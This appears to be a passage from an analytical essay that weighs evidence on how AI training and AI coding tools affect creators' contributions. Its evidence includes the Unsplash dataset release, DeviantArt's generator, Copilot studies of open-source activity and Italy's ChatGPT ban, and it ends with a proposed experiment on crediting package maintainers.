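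Professionals seem to have reacted more strongly than amateurs. Photographers with an "Available for hire" badge on their profiles cut their uploads by about 1.6 pictures a month, compared with 0.7 for those without one. Photographers with professional equipment cut theirs by 1.2, compared with 0.7 for the rest. But anyone who had used a Canon or Nikon camera counted as having professional equipment, so that group must include many hobbyists. Professionals may also have cut more pictures simply because they uploaded more to begin with.

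Slightly more of the included photographers left the site altogether. By May 2023, about 4.5 per cent of their accounts had disappeared, compared with 3.8 per cent in the comparison group. The pictures in the dataset were slightly more likely than other eligible pictures to stay on the site. Photographers who were unhappy about the release therefore mostly stopped adding pictures and left their old ones up. Deleting the old pictures would not have recalled the copies already released.

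The new pictures also became less varied. The researchers converted each picture's keywords into numbers to measure how similar it was to pictures already on the site. New uploads from the included group were about 5 per cent more similar to the existing stock than they would otherwise have been, mostly because of who was still uploading. Individual photographers changed their subjects little, if at all. The study reports that the number of very similar existing pictures rose by 14 to 28 per cent, while Esade gives an increase in repetition of only 2.5 per cent. Keywords are a crude measure, because two very different photographs of a lake can have the same ones.

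### How far to trust the 40 per cent

The two groups of photographers differed even though the query selected pictures more or less arbitrarily. Someone with 50 eligible pictures was far more likely to have a picture selected than someone with only one. Before the release, included photographers uploaded about three pictures a month and the comparison group about one.

This matters because people often lose interest in a hobby over time. Suppose everyone cut their uploads by 30 per cent for that reason. Included photographers would upload 0.9 fewer pictures a month and the others 0.3 fewer, so the comparison would show a fall of 0.6 that the dataset had not caused. Peukert and colleagues partly address this problem. The gap between the groups was steady for 18 months before the release, and a method based on proportional changes gave broadly similar results, although the heaviest uploaders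 strongly influenced those results. The researchers also found a fall of 40 per cent when they left out the most active tenth of photographers.

The timing is also a problem, because the "after" period starts in June 2020, when Unsplash created the dataset, and Unsplash didn't announce it until 6 August. The researchers describe the fall as immediate, but any part of it before the announcement can't have been a reaction to the news.

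To react to being included, photographers also had to know that their pictures were in the Lite dataset. Unsplash announced the release on its blog and summarised its blog posts in a newsletter that new members receive by default. The announcement described both datasets, so a photographer would probably have had to search the files to see which one her pictures were in. The researchers argue that people must have known, because those with several pictures in the dataset reacted more strongly. That is reasonable, but those people had also been uploading more than three times as much, so the problem of fading hobbies affects this comparison most.

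I would therefore treat 40 per cent as a rough figure. The larger fall after August 2022 is some evidence that creators were reacting to AI, since image generators were suddenly in the news then.

### If Unsplash had released everything

An earlier version of the study estimates what would have happened if Unsplash had released the whole catalogue for commercial AI use. The number of pictures per contributor grew by 51 per cent between June 2020 and May 2023. Included photographers were 4.2 per cent of contributors and, by the main estimate, added only about 60 per cent of what they otherwise would have. Without the release, growth would have been

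0.51 ÷ (1 − 0.042 + 0.042 × 0.6) ≈ 0.52.

If every contributor had reacted the same way, growth would have been 0.6 × 0.52 ≈ 0.31, which is 39 per cent below the actual figure. The researchers found a fall of 50 per cent when they used everyone outside the Lite dataset as the comparison group. At that rate, releasing the whole catalogue would have roughly halved the flow of new pictures.

The same calculation puts the loss from the actual release at 2 per cent, or about 19,000 pictures. That estimate looks too low because it treats all contributors as equally active. If 8,298 photographers each uploaded 1.1 fewer pictures a month for nearly three years, Unsplash lost around 320,000 pictures, roughly a tenth of what it would otherwise have gained.

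The estimate for the whole catalogue could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that a beginner with no selected pictures would react like a photographer whose work the editors had chosen, and that people would mind as much if Unsplash treated everybody the same way.

### Whether the photographers were reacting to lost credit

Unsplash's licence has never required users to credit the photographer. The site first used CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up one's rights in a work. In June 2017 it switched to its own licence, which doesn't require credit either, as Creative Commons' *Community update* explained at the time. Developers who fetch pictures through Unsplash's programming interface must give credit under its guidelines. Unsplash only encourages everyone else to do so, as a way of thanking photographers.

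The release kept the photographers' names, as Aldred noted in *Unsplash has released over 2 million images*. The Lite dataset lists each photographer's username, first name and last name, according to Unsplash's description of its fields. An image model trained on the pictures would probably produce new ones without naming anyone, but a designer who downloaded a picture in 2019 could also leave out the photographer's name.

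So these photographers weren't reacting to the loss of a right to attribution, but they may still have cared about being seen. A photographer might give away a picture of a lake in the hope that a designer will look at her profile and hire her. Using the picture to train a model doesn't give her that chance. Photographers who were available for hire reacted more strongly, which fits this explanation, but fear of competition would explain it equally well.

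Esade points out that nobody asked the photographers for their reasons, but the dates offer some clues. Most of the fall came before August 2022, and few photographers in 2020 can have expected image generators to compete with them. Fear of competition is a better explanation for the further fall after August 2022. Unpaid commercial use wasn't new, because the licence already let any company use a picture in an advertisement for free. The change in 2020 was that Unsplash had handed over the pictures in bulk, without asking, for a purpose that many contributors had probably never considered. If the early fall was a reaction to the dataset, losing control of their pictures seems the most likely reason.

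Photographers whose work was in the training set were also three times as likely as the comparison group to have joined Unsplash+ by April 2024. Unsplash+, a paid service launched in October 2022, forbids the use of its pictures for AI training. It offers photographers both money and control, so it's unclear which of them they joined for. More active photographers may also have been more likely to join anyway.

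The researchers could also see recent Instagram posts for 1,084 of the photographers. This group uploaded about half a picture less per month to Unsplash, while their Instagram posting didn't change. Technical limits meant the sample contained mainly less active accounts, but the result suggests that these photographers objected to Unsplash rather than to publishing online. Because Instagram posts carry the account's name, the result is consistent with a wish for credit, but it is equally consistent with anger at Unsplash.

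### DeviantArt's image generator

On 11 November 2022, DeviantArt, a large online gallery where artists show and sell their work, launched an image generator called DreamUp. DeviantArt made all the art on the site available as training data by default. Artists protested, and DeviantArt reversed the default after two days.

Lin compared 4,388 digital artists, who draw on computers and tablets, with 559 craft artists, who make things like jewellery and dolls and post photographs of them. DeviantArt had featured work by all of them before 2021, and none had labelled any work as made with AI. After the launch, digital artists published 21 per cent fewer works relative to the craft artists.

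That figure comes from the method Lin considers most suitable for counts that are often zero. An ordinary regression gives 12 per cent, which isn't statistically significant. The craft artists also posted slightly more after the launch, which accounts for some of the gap. But some artists had closed their accounts before Lin collected the data, so the true fall may have been larger.

As on Unsplash, the reaction seems to have been limited to one site. Lin tracked 1,467 of the artists on Instagram, where the digital artists posted about as much as before. They also didn't keep their best pieces off DeviantArt, judging by the likes and comments their work received on Instagram. Lin suggests that they may still have wanted to show their ability and gain recognition on DeviantArt, where games and animation companies look for artists to hire. If so, the desire for recognition was a reason to keep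 publishing despite AI.

Lin attributes the fall to concern about copyright in training data, but the comparison doesn't separate that concern from other possible causes. Although DeviantArt's default applied to both craft and digital artists, the groups differed in how easily a model could imitate or replace their work. Digital artists had also faced Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion since the summer. Dazed reported that DreamUp ran on Stable Diffusion, and *Creatives Fight Back* calls DreamUp a "vanilla implementation". So artists saw DeviantArt side with AI and add an existing model to the site at the same time as they learned that their work might help train later ones.

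DeviantArt's representative Levy said that there was no "mass exodus" of artists and that the site was approaching 110 million registered users, up from roughly 36 million when Wix bought it (Tubefilter, 2026). That number could have grown even if artists left, because it includes people who only look at art and people who signed up years ago and never came back. New artists may also have replaced the work that established ones withheld. About 11 per cent of the artists in Lin's sample used AI, and those of them who were on the site before DreamUp launched published 55 to 60 per cent more works afterwards.

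### Lofter and Graffiti Kingdom

Lofter, a Chinese site for sharing art and writing, introduced its own image generator in March 2023. Lin reports that Huang, Fu and Ghose found that artists then published 40 to 50 per cent fewer works. Prolific artists and those who also used other sites cut back most. Lofter later removed the generator, but the artists didn't return to their old level of output. Since the tool was no longer competing with them on the site, this suggests that they had stopped trusting Lofter or had got used to posting elsewhere.

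The opposite happened on Graffiti Kingdom, another Chinese art site, where activity rose after a ban on AI. This could be because fewer machine-made pictures were competing for attention, or because artists saw the ban as a sign that the site was on their side. The ban didn't remove anyone's pictures from training sets that companies had already collected.

Artists are much more likely to notice a site launching a generator or banning AI than a dataset that few of them will ever open. The Chinese results are therefore good evidence that creators respond to how a site treats them, but weak evidence about how they respond to training alone.

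### How far photographers resemble programmers

A photographer can easily stop uploading to Unsplash. She still has her pictures, can show them on Instagram, and nobody depends on her new uploads. A programmer who stops maintaining the date library may find that her own programs break along with other people's. Many programmers also write free code because they need it themselves or because an employer pays them to, and they would still have those reasons if a company trained a model on it. This suggests that programmers would react less strongly than photographers.

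But Unsplash's photographers agreed from the start that anyone could use their pictures without naming them, while the date library's author chose the MIT licence, which requires copies to keep the copyright notice. In the designer experiment by Sprigman and colleagues, people put a higher price on credit if they already had it. A programmer who thinks a model has taken away her credit could therefore be angrier than a photographer who had agreed to do without it.

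Programmers also have fewer ways to keep their work from one company while still sharing it with everyone else. A photographer who distrusts Unsplash can post somewhere else under her own name, but the programmer who wrote the date library has to make it public for it to be useful as open source, and an AI company can copy it from whichever site it is on. The programmer's main alternatives are to stop publishing new versions or to close the code, which would hurt users as much as the company.

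## What has happened to open-source contribution

If programmers publish free code partly for credit, and AI reduces the credit they get, they should eventually publish less or do different work. Koren and colleagues' model predicts a steep fall in contributions. So far, most studies have found that open-source activity rose when programmers got AI tools. But the tools make code quicker to write, so activity can rise even if people are less keen to contribute.

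### The staged arrival of Copilot

When Copilot became available in programmers' editors in October 2021, it supported Python but not R, although people use both languages for data analysis. In *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation*, Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer (2024) matched 1,187 popular Python packages with as many R packages that had been similarly active, and compared the number of commits, or saved changes to the code, in each group over time. Their data end in late 2022, when R programmers also gained an assistant in ChatGPT.

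Python packages gained about 6.8 commits a quarter relative to R packages, a 40 per cent rise on an earlier average of 17.2. Two other versions of the calculation gave rises of 32 and 28 per cent, and comparing the Python packages with their own record from 2016 to 2018 gave 20 to 27 per cent. Activity also rose in Rust, which Copilot supported, relative to Haskell, which it didn't.

Most of the extra work was upkeep. Only 0.8 of the 6.8 additional commits added a new function to the package. These commits were already rarer, and they also grew more slowly, by 20 per cent compared with 49 per cent for the rest. New versions came out only about 10 per cent more often. If the date library followed this pattern, its author would fix more bugs and tidy more code, but users would see few new features.

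A 40 per cent rise is surprisingly large for a tool that few people had. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* that until June 2022, GitHub gave access only to selected users, mainly GitHub and Microsoft employees and the maintainers of popular projects. Many of the Python packages were popular enough for their maintainers to qualify. The estimates were also generally larger when Yeverechyahu and colleagues left out the first three quarters, as one would expect if the effect grew with access. But interest in machine learning was drawing people to Python in the same period, and comparing Python with its own past can't remove that influence.

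The study also can't show how programmers reacted to AI training on their code, because the two groups differed in whether they could use Copilot. Public code in both languages had probably gone into the model, since it could write R and GitHub left R out of Copilot for business reasons. Copilot didn't credit programmers in either language.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) uses the ban to study what programmers did when they suddenly lost an AI tool and then got it back. It follows 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it.

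When Italians lost access to ChatGPT, their commits, pull requests and new repositories fell by 6.4 per cent relative to the other two countries. Their use of programming languages that were new to them fell by 8.4 per cent. When access was restored, they reviewed code, reported problems and joined discussions 9.6 per cent more. ChatGPT affected beginners' output most, while more experienced programmers gained more in discussion and learning.

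The first two figures come from the start of the ban and the third from its end. The evidence that ChatGPT was the cause would be strongest if all three measures fell and then recovered. An earlier study by Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the four days before the ban with its first four days and found no significant overall change in output, though less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues reply that software takes longer than four days to write and review.

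Four weeks is also very short for a study of credit. A maintainer who loses heart because nobody notices her work might take a year or more to stop, and the ban didn't remove her code from the model. Still, the rise in discussion suggests that AI doesn't always stop programmers from talking to each other. For example, a chatbot can't decide whether the date library should accept a proposed change, so people still have to discuss that with its author.

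### What happened to maintainers' work

In June 2022, GitHub began giving Copilot free to maintainers of its most popular projects, which it chose with an undisclosed ranking. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) compared maintainers just above the cut-off with those just below it, who should have been much alike. Coding's share of activity was 5.4 percentage points higher among eligible maintainers. The share for project management, which includes handling reported problems and reviewing other people's changes, was 10 points lower. Eligible maintainers also explored more projects that were new to them, but worked with about 17 fewer people, compared with a norm of 22.

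This is good news for the many maintainers who say in surveys that they would rather write code than run a project. But it could reduce the recognition they get, because a programmer's collaborators know best what she can do.

The effects look too large, though. Free access only raised the share of maintainers who ever used Copilot from about 10 to 16 per cent. Even if those 16 per cent accounted for the whole change, each would have had to cut project management by about 60 percentage points on average, when it made up only about 40 per cent of a typical maintainer's activity to begin with. Either something else differed between the groups, or the records missed a lot of Copilot use.

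Xu and colleagues studied 2,755 open-source projects owned by Microsoft from July 2020 to July 2022, comparing five languages that Copilot officially supported in its preview with seven that it didn't. They found that core developers, the quarter who had made the most commits before Copilot, reviewed 6.5 per cent more code and made 19 per cent fewer commits of their own. The least active contributors made 43.5 per cent more commits. Proposed changes needed 2.4 per cent more follow-up commits after submission.

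The two studies can both be right about reviewing, because Copilot may save a maintainer time when she uses it but give her more to review when others use it. Hoffmann and colleagues compared maintainers who had free access with maintainers who didn't. Both groups received changes from contributors who could use Copilot, so any extra submissions would have reached both groups, and the comparison would not show their effect. In the study by Xu and colleagues, contributors in the supported languages could also use the tool, and somebody had to check what they sent in.

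The 19 per cent fall in commits is less reliable than the 6.5 per cent rise in reviews. People selected for being unusually busy in one year tend to do less the next, and those selected for being quiet tend to do more, with or without AI. Data from the unsupported languages could show how much of this would have happened anyway, but Xu and colleagues' equation has no separate term for how core developers changed in those languages. A return to normal can't so easily explain why the same people reviewed more, although programmers often move from writing to reviewing as they become senior.

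Many of the developers in these projects were probably Microsoft employees, whose pay didn't depend on public recognition. A volunteer who spends an extra hour on review has less time for the work that she enjoys and that people notice. She could stop contributing for that reason even if she were credited in every model's output.

### When code becomes weaker evidence of skill

Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, studies how programmers respond when AI makes their code weaker evidence of their skill. Ye's model has two kinds of work: coding, which AI helps with, and creative work such as starting a new project, which it doesn't. What employers see is

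coding output = *A* × effort on coding + talent + noise from AI + luck

creative output = effort on creative work + talent + luck

where *A* is the boost that AI gives to effort. Employers want to know the programmer's talent. They allow for the effort they expect from her and judge her talent by what is left, paying more attention to the less noisy output:

weight on coding = *p*(coding) ÷ [*p*(coding) + *p*(creative work) + *p*(what employers already believe)].

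Here *p* is precision, or one divided by the variance of the noise. An employer already has a precise idea of a senior programmer's talent, so new work changes it little. A junior's reputation depends much more on her latest project.

Suppose every precision is 1 for a junior before AI, and that the only difference for a senior is that employers' existing belief has a precision of 8. AI then makes effort on coding 20 per cent more productive, but adds noise with a variance of 3, which cuts the precision of coding to a quarter. For the junior, the weight on coding falls from 1/3 to 1/9, and the weight on creative work rises from 1/3 to 4/9. The reward for a little more effort, counting pay now and reputation later, is *A* × (1 + weight) for coding and 1 + weight for creative work. With these invented numbers it comes to:

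| Reward for extra effort | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Junior, coding | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Junior, creative work | 1.33 | 1.44 |
| Senior, coding | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Senior, creative work | 1.10 | 1.11 |

So the junior has a reason to move towards creative work, and the senior towards coding.

Ye infers signalling value from what programmers do and who hires them, because it can't be observed directly. The data cover 26,026 GitHub accounts of people who wrote open-source code for US public companies between 2021 and 2023. Ye compares the 25% of programmers who worked most in languages that AI handles well, such as Python, with everyone else, before and after Copilot's general release in June 2022. Ye classifies programmers with above-median time on GitHub as senior.

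Highly exposed seniors became 1.67 percentage points more likely to contribute code to their companies' projects in a given month. The likelihood for juniors barely changed, although many other studies find that AI helps less experienced people most. Juniors didn't start more projects, but their projects seem to have improved. After Copilot, projects by highly exposed all-junior teams were worth 14 per cent more to their companies, and other programmers more often copied them to build on.

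The job records are the most direct evidence about signalling. A current employer already knows how good its programmers are, but other companies have to judge from what they can see. If AI has changed what they can learn from public code, the effects should appear when people change companies. Ye matched 12,858 of the programmers to LinkedIn profiles and found this pattern. Highly exposed juniors became 1.44 percentage points more likely to change employers in a given quarter, but no more likely to change jobs within a company. Those who had started a project for their employer before Copilot became 1 point more likely to move to a more senior job elsewhere, while the others became 0.59 points more likely to move to a less senior one.

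These results fit the signalling theory, but demand for Python programmers could also explain them. Exposure depends on the languages people used, and young AI companies were seeking Python programmers in 2023. The juniors who had started projects were promoted mainly by moving to private companies. They had started those projects before Copilot, so their promotions don't show that employers rewarded anyone for changing how they worked.

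The project values are even less certain, because Ye infers them from how a company's share price moved within three days of a project's release. In Ye's August 2025 draft, investors reacted well overall to projects from highly exposed teams. In the December version, which identifies project founders differently and uses different statistical controls, the value of such projects fell by 20 per cent. In both versions, junior teams did better than senior ones.

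If Ye is right, programmers responded to a loss of recognition by changing what they worked on rather than giving up. But the programmers Ye studied all worked for companies, and even the juniors typically had several years' experience. Someone who maintains a date library in her spare time may not be able to switch to more original work, because her users need the library to keep working. Naming sources in a model's answers wouldn't restore this kind of recognition, because employers would still wonder whether the programmer or her AI tool had written the code.

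### Closures and restrictions in 2026

Some projects closed their source code or withdrew payments to contributors in 2026, but the reasons people gave had little to do with attribution. In January, curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws. Xu and colleagues write that AI-generated reports had overwhelmed the project, taking up reviewers' attention without giving them anything they could act on. In April, Cal.com closed its source code amid the worries about copying that Bleasel described.

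The third case is decomp.dev, a site for hobbyists who reconstruct the source code of old video games from the finished programs. One game used to take a team of volunteers years, but AI agents can now do much of the work. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (October 2026) reported that the site announced in October that it would close because AI had broken the community side of the hobby.

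decomp.dev comes closest to a loss of recognition. People who spend years on a hard shared task presumably learn which of them are good at it, and they lose that when an agent finishes the task first. But putting the volunteers' names on the agent's output wouldn't bring back the years of working together.

curl's experience suggests that rewards can cause trouble once contributions are cheap to make. The project offered money for reports, and AI let people produce reports without finding anything. Credit could have the same effect. If a contribution to a famous project looks good on a CV and an agent can write one in minutes, people looking for work have a reason to send in more of them. For a while, the wish for credit could therefore increase the number of contributions while making the average one worse. The 43.5 per cent rise in commits among Microsoft's least active contributors fits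 this idea, but it fits equally well if Copilot simply helped more people fix bugs that bothered them.

Three cases can't show how often each reason applies. Projects with many users tend to explain themselves when they change course, and journalists write about them. The author of a small library who gradually loses interest because nobody mentions it any more will probably stop answering messages. If lost credit is driving people away, many are probably leaving this way, without giving a reason.

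### Why counts of code no longer measure motivation

Economists could once treat commits as a rough measure of effort in open source, but they no longer can, because AI lets programmers do more in the same time. Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which programmers with Copilot completed about 26 per cent more tasks. At that rate, they could cut their hours by a fifth and still finish as much as before (1 ÷ 1.26 ≈ 0.79). A study that counted their commits would find no change, even though they were a good deal less willing to give their time.

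That experiment tested an early assistant that completed code as people typed. An agent can now make a series of commits, often under its user's name, while the user does something else. The date library's author might have made 20 commits in four evenings. If she now spends one evening checking 40 commits that an agent made under her name, GitHub will show twice as many contributions from her.

Counts of packages have the same problem, because they can rise sharply even when the reward falls. In the example based on Koren and colleagues' model, the number of packages would rise from 50 to 75 if the reward fell by 70 per cent but AI cut the cost of sharing by 80 per cent.

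Measuring shares of activity doesn't solve this. Suppose a maintainer's recorded actions are 44 per cent coding, 37 per cent project management and 19 per cent other things. If an AI tool lets her make 25 per cent more commits in the same time, coding rises to about 50 per cent of the total and project management falls to 33 per cent, even though she divides her time as she did before. Hoffmann and colleagues report that their results also hold for absolute numbers, which helps, but a commit still doesn't take a fixed amount of time.

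All these studies also count only public activity. A programmer who moves her work to private repositories because she doesn't want companies to train on it would look the same in their data as one who has stopped programming. Someone who looked only at Unsplash could have made a similar mistake about the photographers who uploaded less there but kept posting on Instagram.

Researchers would get better measures by studying people instead of code. They could ask maintainers how many hours they spend, and check how long they stay, whether they answer users and whether newcomers take over when they leave. They could also study paid maintainers separately. Commits are easier to collect than any of this, which is probably why so many studies use them.

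### A comparison that would isolate credit

Even with perfect measures of effort, these studies couldn't separate the effect of changes in credit from AI's other effects. In all of them, programmers differed in whether they could use an AI tool, or in how much it could help them. A tool simultaneously affects how long code takes to write, how many changes strangers send in and how employers judge the result. None of the studies compared creators whom AI tools named with similar creators whom the tools didn't name.

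An AI company could make that comparison. Its coding agent already has a record of the packages it installs. For a random half of the less famous ones, the agent could tell the user who maintains the package and link to the project, and for the other half it could say nothing. The agent would have to choose packages in the same way for both groups, so that it didn't install the credited ones more often. The company would also have to put competing packages in the same group, because crediting one date library and not its rival might draw users away from the rival.

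Researchers would first check whether the named projects got more visitors, questions and offers of work. After a year or two, they would check whether the maintainers of those projects spent more hours on them or were less likely to abandon them. If 15 per cent of unnamed maintainers gave up within a year and naming reduced this to 12 per cent, the experiment would need about 2,000 projects in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if it assigned competing packages together.

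A third group of maintainers could receive a monthly count of the people who used their package through the agent, while users saw no names. If this group kept maintaining their packages as long as the named maintainers did, knowing that their work was useful would seem to be enough for them. If only the named maintainers kept going, that would be much better evidence that people maintain free software for recognition.

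The experiment would test attribution for packages that an agent installs. It couldn't test cases where a model writes its own date function after training on thousands of libraries, because nobody can reliably say whom to credit.
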